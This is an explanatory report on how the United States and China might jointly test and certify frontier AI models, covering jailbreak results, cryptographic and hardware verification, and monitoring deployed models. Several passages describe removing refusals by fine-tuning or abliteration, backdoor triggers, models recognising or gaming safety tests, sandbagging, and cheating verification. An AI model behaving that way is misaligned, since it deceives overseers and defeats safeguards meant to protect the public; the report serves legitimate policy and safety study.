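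The Chinese testers' main handicap is access. CAISI's agreements with American developers let it test their models with the outer filters switched off, and it has tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users. A Chinese laboratory that buys ordinary access tests the model and its filters together. If the product refuses to help with a virus, the laboratory cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer, so it may underestimate what the developer or a thief could do with the model without the filters.

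### Where the results can be compared

CAISI in the United States and Shanghai AI Lab in China both tested DeepSeek's 2025 models, and their results on cyberattacks are compatible. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models solved fewer hacking tasks than American models. Shanghai AI Lab found that none of the models it tested, from either country, had reached its "yellow line", a fixed threshold. Because CAISI ranked the models against each other and Shanghai AI Lab compared them with a threshold, a headline about dangerous Chinese AI and another about manageable risk could both be accurate.

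The two countries disagree about what counts as harm in political speech. China's filing rules treat subversive answers as a risk, while CAISI counts agreement with party talking points against a model. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of these talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese official could read the higher figure as evidence that the safeguards work. Better testing cannot settle this disagreement, so a certificate meant for both countries would have to leave political speech out.

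Jailbreaking results depend heavily on the attacks used. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust against publicly known jailbreaks, which often made its answers less detailed. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the protected Claude models. They tested a different version with different attacks, and Anthropic sells a competing product. Without a common set of attacks, nobody can say how much of the difference between the CAISI and Anthropic results comes from the model.

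The testers agree most closely on GLM-5.3's ability to attack software. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, which measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the results more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Their agreement is fairly convincing because a Chinese developer may want to boast about this ability, while an American ally may want to warn about it.

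### Getting the same result in two countries

A group of government AI institutes has been trying to make such agreement routine. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. For that meeting, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 on its academic knowledge, tendency to invent facts and command of several languages.

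In the second exercise, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Swahili. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. Members also found that an AI system marking the answers sometimes disagreed with human markers, so two institutes could get different results from identical answers. The third exercise, in 2025, concerned agents that might leak data, commit fraud or attack computers. Because testing agents is new, the participants concentrated on problems of method and drew few conclusions about the models.

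Small choices of method can change a result. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, and the joint report with Britain two weeks later gave it 24%. The first figure has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second has a similar one, the gap is about two standard errors of the difference, so it could be due to chance or a slight change in the set-up. If one institution's figures can differ this much within two weeks, a gap of two or three points between Washington's results and Shanghai's would be no reason to accuse anyone of cheating.

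The number of attempts matters even more for rare successes. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a laboratory that tries once has a 90% chance of reporting that the model cannot do it. A laboratory that tries ten times still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no successes, so two honest laboratories could easily issue opposite statements about the same model.

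UK AISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which supports CAISI's earlier judgment that the two models were about equal in cyber ability overall. But Britain and the United States are close allies and share methods, so a mistake in those methods could mislead both.

China does not belong to the network, although it set up a counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025. NIST notes that the network has published a list of good testing practices and open questions, which Chinese laboratories are free to use. But those laboratories have no say in what the tests measure, and no member sends them the same model and settings to test and then compares the results. The chemical weapons laboratories run this kind of comparison every year, and Russia, China and Iran take part.

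### How fine-tuning undoes a certificate

If a model can be downloaded, a rival can test it, but anyone can also change it, for example by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, usually to adapt a model to a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune an open-weight model on its medical records so that the model writes better discharge letters.

The same technique can remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than twenty cents. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of this closed model as a service and could have screened the examples, but nobody screens what people do with a downloaded copy. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less, so the hospital could weaken its model's safeguards by accident.

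A second technique, called abliteration, needs no training examples of bad behaviour. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 how it works on 13 open models, Chinese ones among them. They recorded a model's internal activity while it read harmful requests and again while it read harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

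They then altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity along that direction. The model largely stopped refusing and lost little of its general ability.

CAISI did not test altered versions of GLM-5.2. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since they cover only what a user can achieve by wording a request cleverly. A good refusal score may still matter to a business that runs the model unchanged, but refusals offer almost no protection against a criminal with modest skills.

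Further training can add dangerous abilities as well as remove safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 less than two months after GLM-5.2, and says that both have the same base model and that all of the improvement came from later training. A certificate rating GLM-5.2 as only moderately good at hacking would have been correct, but further training of the same base model soon produced a model that was much better at it. Z.ai has far more skill and computing power than most people who download its models, though a rival state might have as much.

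A certificate can identify the exact weights by their hash, the kind of digital fingerprint the British used to check Huawei's software. Anyone can then see that the hospital's version differs from the certified one, but not whether the change was dangerous. A more useful certificate for an open-weight model would state what skilled testers could get it to do after trying to remove its safeguards and improve its abilities. That would sound much less reassuring, so many developers would probably prefer a certificate that covers only the original weights.

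### What a rival cannot learn from a download

A model can pass thousands of tests and still contain a trigger that makes it misbehave. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, and compared their spread to that of Huawei's equipment.

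Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every ten million ordinary questions. A tester who asks 10,000 questions has a chance of about 0.1% of meeting it:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.1%

A trigger that appears in one of every 10 million questions would come up about ten times a day in a service that answers 100 million questions daily. Testers who have the weights can search the model's inner workings for signs of a trigger, but no method reliably finds one they have not guessed. Chinese models are also getting better at recognising tests, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

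Testers can also learn little from the weights about how a developer trained them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security company, thought GLM-5.2 might have been illegally trained on American models' answers to copy their abilities. Similar answers could result from copying or from other causes, such as training on the same public text. Z.ai's training records could probably settle the matter, but outsiders can't download them.

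Timing limits a rival's tests too. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released its weights, and they could run only a few cyber evaluations because of the hosting arrangements. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Outsiders could test the model once it was released, but they could not learn what the assessments had found or whether a manager had overruled them.

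A developer may never release its most capable model. An American tester can have every published Chinese model on its servers and still know nothing directly about the one DeepSeek is training now, who has access to it, or whether a thief could copy it. Chinese testers know even less about unreleased American models. A rival can learn these things only if the developer gives someone access.

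## Proposals for a certificate that Washington and Beijing could both check

A developer would be more willing to show a rival its unreleased models and safety decisions if both governments agreed on terms that protected its secrets. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to certify anything, but researchers in both countries have worked out how a shared check might operate.

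### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. The first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

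Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments promised another session in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Neither quoted passage mentions tests, audits or certificates.

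US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each side would then learn what the other's tests cover and leave out. But officials can compare procedures without examining each other's models or accepting each other's test results.

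Much about the incident channel is also undecided. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expressed hope that the November session would settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control. The two governments have not yet defined these terms, so they are far from agreeing on a common pass mark.

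Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work.

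Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate November session on AI. In a Caixin article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still proposing developers' duties before release as the next topic to discuss. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel could still help a later certificate. A government that promptly reported its own developers' accidents would give the other side a reason to believe its favorable safety reports too. An alert could also suspend a model's certificate until the model was retested.

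### How much trust each proposal needs

The least demanding proposal involves no inspection. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer in its own interest, while officials and researchers exchanged warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible now and treats them as a bonus.

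In Sheehan's view, neither side has to believe the other's promises, because a serious conversation tends to reveal whether the other side understands a risk. An official who can explain how her testers catch a model that deliberately does badly on tests has probably dealt with the problem. But this is only evidence of competence, and a competent government can still allow an unsafe model to be released. Sheehan accepts that the talks cannot guarantee action. They also produce nothing a buyer in a third country could rely on.

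Sheehan would not trade looser chip controls for Chinese safety measures, because measures adopted half-heartedly as a concession would not make models safe. The American inspections of Chinese company auditors suggest that he is only partly right. Although China opened the audit files under threat of its companies losing their New York listings, the inspectors were still able to read them. Pressure can give inspectors access, but it is much less likely to make a developer search hard for faults in its own model.

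*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies or models. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Each regulator would inspect its own country's developers, so foreign inspectors would not normally see a developer's secrets. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell chips to that country.

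Such a ban could hurt China far more than a ban on its AI models, because China exports so many other goods. It would also be very hard to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a kettle cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design the thermostat.

Each government would have to trust the other's regulator, which is the larger difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path* acknowledges that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce a treaty consistently, but argues that competence, transparency and oversight are realistic goals. It cites China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese authorities. Because the agency sends its own inspectors, that precedent supports a more intrusive design than the one Trager and colleagues propose. Beijing would also have doubts about an American regulator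 that had to promote American dominance in AI as well.

Brundage and colleagues write that at level 4, the highest assurance level they propose, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. To do so, auditors would have to deal with the dangers that level 3 leaves open, such as compromised hardware. A rival would then have to trust the auditor and the auditor's equipment, but not the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend early trials with the leading developers, but there is not yet a method for reaching level 4.

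They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with a government giving final approval to its standards. That approval would add legitimacy within one country, but between rivals both governments would have to give it, so either could block the standards.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe, examines how to turn a broad goal into concrete, checkable claims. For example, nobody can check "this model is safe", but a laboratory can check whether a particular file of weights refused 95% of a particular set of requests. The paper then discusses three complementary ways to verify such claims, which broadly rely on inspectors (oversight-based), mathematics (proof-based) and monitored machines (infrastructure-based). It cautions that these mechanisms vary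 in maturity and need more research and testing.

Monitored machines feature most in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, for example that spies and soldiers would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might cover that work too. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme would put verification hardware in data centres and build a separate centre, checked by both sides, to run tests without exposing secrets.

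Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing supports the same general approach in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). She rejects the idea that rivals must rebuild trust before they cooperate, and points out that Cold War arms control did not wait for it. She and Sheehan agree that cooperation can begin without trust, but Sheehan would start with conversation, and Dong with technical tools that make deception harder and more costly.

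Washington and Beijing could research verification jointly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers it one of the more suitable areas for cooperation, because work on it gives away less to a rival than most other safety research.

### One test, step by step

In the basic scheme described by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves the result to another party, who sees nothing else. Suppose the Chinese government wants to know whether a closed American model would help someone attack a power grid. The details below are hypothetical, since the two countries have never run such a test.

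The developer first calculates hashes of the model's weights and of the filters, tools and settings that customers will use, and gives these short fingerprints to both governments. The weights' fingerprint doesn't reveal them, but nobody can find different weights that match it, so the developer cannot later swap in a better-behaved model or train the old one on the test.

Each government then writes 200 test items and publishes their hashes, so that it can't replace an item after seeing a result it dislikes. It adds a long random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise the other side could guess the wording, hash the guess and see whether it matched. Both governments encrypt their items so that only the test machine can open them.

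Engineers from both countries inspect the machine and the program that will run the test. Each side builds the program from the same source code and compares the results, as the British tried to do with Huawei's software. The machine checks that the model weights and test items match their fingerprints, then issues an attestation identifying the program, model and test items it is using.

The machine is not connected to any network. It gives the model each item ten times, because a dangerous answer may be rare. The program marks the answers by rules that both sides accepted beforehand. The machine releases only two numbers, which count the American items and the Chinese items on which the model gave useful help with an attack. Staff from both countries read this output before releasing it and then destroy the machine's memory.

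It is easy to calculate the most these numbers could reveal. Each score has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so together they carry at most

log₂(201 × 201) ≈ 15.3 bits

or about two typed characters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in the scores. A tester could still write an item whose mark depended on some detail of the developer's training method and learn the answer to one valuable question. The two sides would therefore have to limit how often anyone could repeat the test.

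A Chinese reader should give more weight to the score on the Chinese items, because an American agency could have shown its own items to the developer months earlier. But China could write items that every model would fail. The machine could check for this by running the same items on two open-weight models that both sides already know, one harmless and the other skilled at hacking and stripped of its safeguards. The Chinese items are unfair if the harmless model fails them, and the American items are too easy if the dangerous model passes them. The chemical weapons laboratories use blanks and controls for a similar purpose.

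These known models also mean that neither government has to read the other's test questions, which matters because a good test of dangerous knowledge can be dangerous itself. Someone who read a set of questions about making a virus more infectious would learn which steps the question writers considered important. Sheehan notes that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. Harack and colleagues recommend "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" as one practice.

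### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

The test above depends on a secure chip, which keeps the contents of its memory encrypted, even from the machine's owner, and signs the attestation with a secret key that its manufacturer installed. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. It is attached to a result and lets a reader verify mathematically that the computation was correct without seeing the private data used in it.

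| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | A genuine chip reported running the named program and model | The committed model really gives these answers to these items |
| Whom the reader must trust | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | The mathematics and the checking software, which the reader can write for itself |
| Where the weights go | Into the shared machine | Nowhere; they stay with the developer |
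| Who can read the test items | Nobody, if the machine is sound | The developer |
| Speed in published work | Within about 7% of normal for typical queries, on models of up to 70 billion parameters | Up to 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters |

Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured the figure for secure hardware in 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chip. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a secure environment, without requiring the model's owner and the auditor to trust each other. Speed is therefore not the main obstacle.

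Attestation is weakest against someone who has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025 American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors. They showed that an attacker could also use such keys to undermine Nvidia's attestations. The attack requires access to the machine's memory modules, which a developer has if the machine is in its own building. A forged attestation looks exactly like a real one, so both countries would have to guard the machine from the day it left the factory.

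Beijing would also object that American companies design the leading secure chips. Washington could order a manufacturer to hand over its keys, and inspecting the test program would not reveal this. Washington would have the same objection to Chinese chips. But the two sides could run the test twice, once on American chips and once on Chinese ones. A rigged American chip would presumably raise the American model's score and a rigged Chinese chip would lower it, so if both machines produced the same score, each side would have good reason to accept it. The test can run slowly, so Chinese chips could be used even if they are years behind, as Bessent claims. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the two sides would have to decide in advance how close the scores should be.

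Running the test on Chinese chips would bring back the espionage problem, because an American developer would have to load its most valuable file, the model's weights, into a machine built by the rival. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft already burden the talks. Chinese ministries have similar worries and have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop them from spreading improperly. A Chinese developer might therefore need a licence to send its weights abroad.

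A data centre in a neutral country, with American and Chinese guards, would reduce the risk of theft, but few developers would want to be the first to use it. The operators could start with an open-weight model, because its weights are already public. They could invite American and Chinese hackers to try to extract the weights from the data centre or falsify a score, and then publish the results. It would be reasonable to ask developers for a closed model only after several such tests.

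Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of these problems, but they take a lot of computing time. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model a hundred times larger would need about 25 hours for each run, and a test with 10,000 runs would take one machine more than 28 years. Later systems may well be faster.

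Sampling makes this far cheaper. The developer commits to all 10,000 answers, and the rival then picks 100 at random and asks for proofs of those alone. That takes about 104 days on one machine, or roughly a day on a hundred. If the developer has falsified 5% of its answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one false answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

However, a developer that falsified only one answer would have a 99% chance of escaping detection. For rare but catastrophic answers, the rival would have to demand a proof of every run.

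With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer has to see the test items because it does the computation. It has already committed to the model's weights, so it can't adapt that model to the items, but it can train its next model on them. A government would also have to show a foreign company any questions about viruses that it wanted to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit items that are harmless to disclose and easy to replace, such as requests that a model should refuse. Secure hardware is better for testing dangerous knowledge, provided that both sides trust the hardware.

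### Whether the test measures safety

Both methods can prove that a particular model got a particular score, but not that the score is strong evidence of the model's safety. If an unsafe model recognises the test half the time, as in the earlier example, a pass leaves a rival who suspects the certifier 58% confident that the model is safe, and one who trusts the certifier completely only 63% confident. All the cryptography and guards would add at most five percentage points. The machine could even make the test easier to recognise, because 400 carefully written items in a row look very much like an exam. Mixing the items with long stretches of ordinary work would help disguise them but slow the test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of evaluating models.

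Some researchers would verify something simpler than safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe. But it considers AI safety too poorly understood for verification to rely on safety cases, so it uses limits on the computing power used in a model's initial training. Inspectors can estimate computing power from chips, electricity and time, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. For example, a limit on initial training would have missed GLM-5.3's gain in hacking ability, which came from later training.

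The two countries also disagree about who should define safety. Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". She has a point, given that American officials promote their own industry alongside AI safety. But she objects mainly to who writes the standards, and much less to the dangers they cover. American testers would recognise nearly all of her own list of abilities to test before release, which includes writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge, and deception and manipulation.

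A first joint certificate could therefore cover a few dangers that both governments already fear, such as help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and escape from human control. The two governments would still have to agree on a pass mark, and one whose developers were ahead might prefer a lenient one. Dong expects arguments over red lines and where test data comes from to continue even with good verification. If the certificate reported scores without a verdict, each government could apply its own pass mark, but the certificate would be less useful to a buyer without experts to consult.

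### Whether the certified model is the one in use

An attestation from the test machine covers only what happened in that machine, so the developer could serve its customers a different model the next morning. Somebody would also have to check that the model running on a given set of computers is the one that passed certain tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, which is building verification tools, lists this claim and gives the example of a model that a developer uses only internally, for AI research.

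*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how to check that a data centre is running the certified model. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, records what goes into and out of the servers. The operator commits to these records by publishing their hashes. Later, inspectors pick some records at random, and a machine with no outside connection runs the same requests through the certified weights. If the answers match, the servers were using the certified model. The inspectors learn only whether the answers matched, so customers' conversations and the developer's weights stay private.

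For the rerun to work, the operator must also record the random numbers the model used, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Even then, tiny rounding differences can change a word, so inspectors must allow a margin of error. A dishonest operator could hide a small change to the model inside that margin, but probably could not hide the use of a different model.

Even a small sample catches substitution on any scale. Suppose the developer uses an uncertified model for 1% of its answers and inspectors check 500 records a day. Their chance of catching it on the first day is

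1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If the developer uses the uncertified model for only one answer in 10,000, the chance of catching the substitution on a given day falls to about 5%, but the chance of catching it within a hundred days is 99.3%. A developer that cheated for only one afternoon, perhaps to help its government with one cyberattack, could still go undetected.

Routine updates by honest developers would create more work for inspectors than cheating by dishonest ones. Every update to the weights changes the fingerprint, so a strict scheme would cancel the certificate each time a developer corrected a minor fault. Brundage and colleagues suggest combining continuous automatic monitoring with a special review after any major change and periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions. Dong similarly writes that verification "cannot be a one-off certificate".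 In a joint scheme, the test machine could rerun its automatic tests on every update, and the two governments would send inspectors only when a score changed.

A network tap also gives an inspector permanent access to a rival's data centre, which security officials in either country would strongly object to. The operator could reduce the danger by buying simple devices that only copy and hash traffic, opening a few at random to check for hidden parts, and keeping the records on its own premises. The rival would have to rely on seals, surprise visits and records it picked at random. The American inspectors who read Chinese audit files in Hong Kong accepted similar terms. They chose the files but did not take the sensitive data away.

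### Models that nobody declared

None of these proposals covers a model that a developer or an army trains at an undeclared site. Ruling out secret models is far harder than certifying a declared one, because a government would have to prove that no such model exists anywhere on its territory, while the developer of a declared model has to prove something about one file. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, so watching only the largest sites would not be enough.

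*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Some, such as satellite images and estimates of electricity use, need little or no help from the suspected country. Others depend on its permission to inspect, or on rules about the chips. Satellite images can show a large building with a lot of cooling equipment, but not whether the computers inside are training a model or forecasting the weather.

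Employees often know about activity that satellites miss. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, includes whistleblower protections among its mechanisms for checking developers' claims. But an American engineer who told Beijing about a secret model would risk prosecution as a spy, and a Chinese engineer who told Washington would risk even more. Both would be safer reporting to a joint body that the two governments had authorised by law, but each government would have to pass that law despite its interest in secrecy.

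A certificate is still worth having when some models are secret, but it shouldn't overstate what it covers. A hospital that uses a declared model needs to know about that model, even if an army has secret ones. The certificate could name the weights, data centres and dates it covers, and leave everything else to the intelligence agencies.
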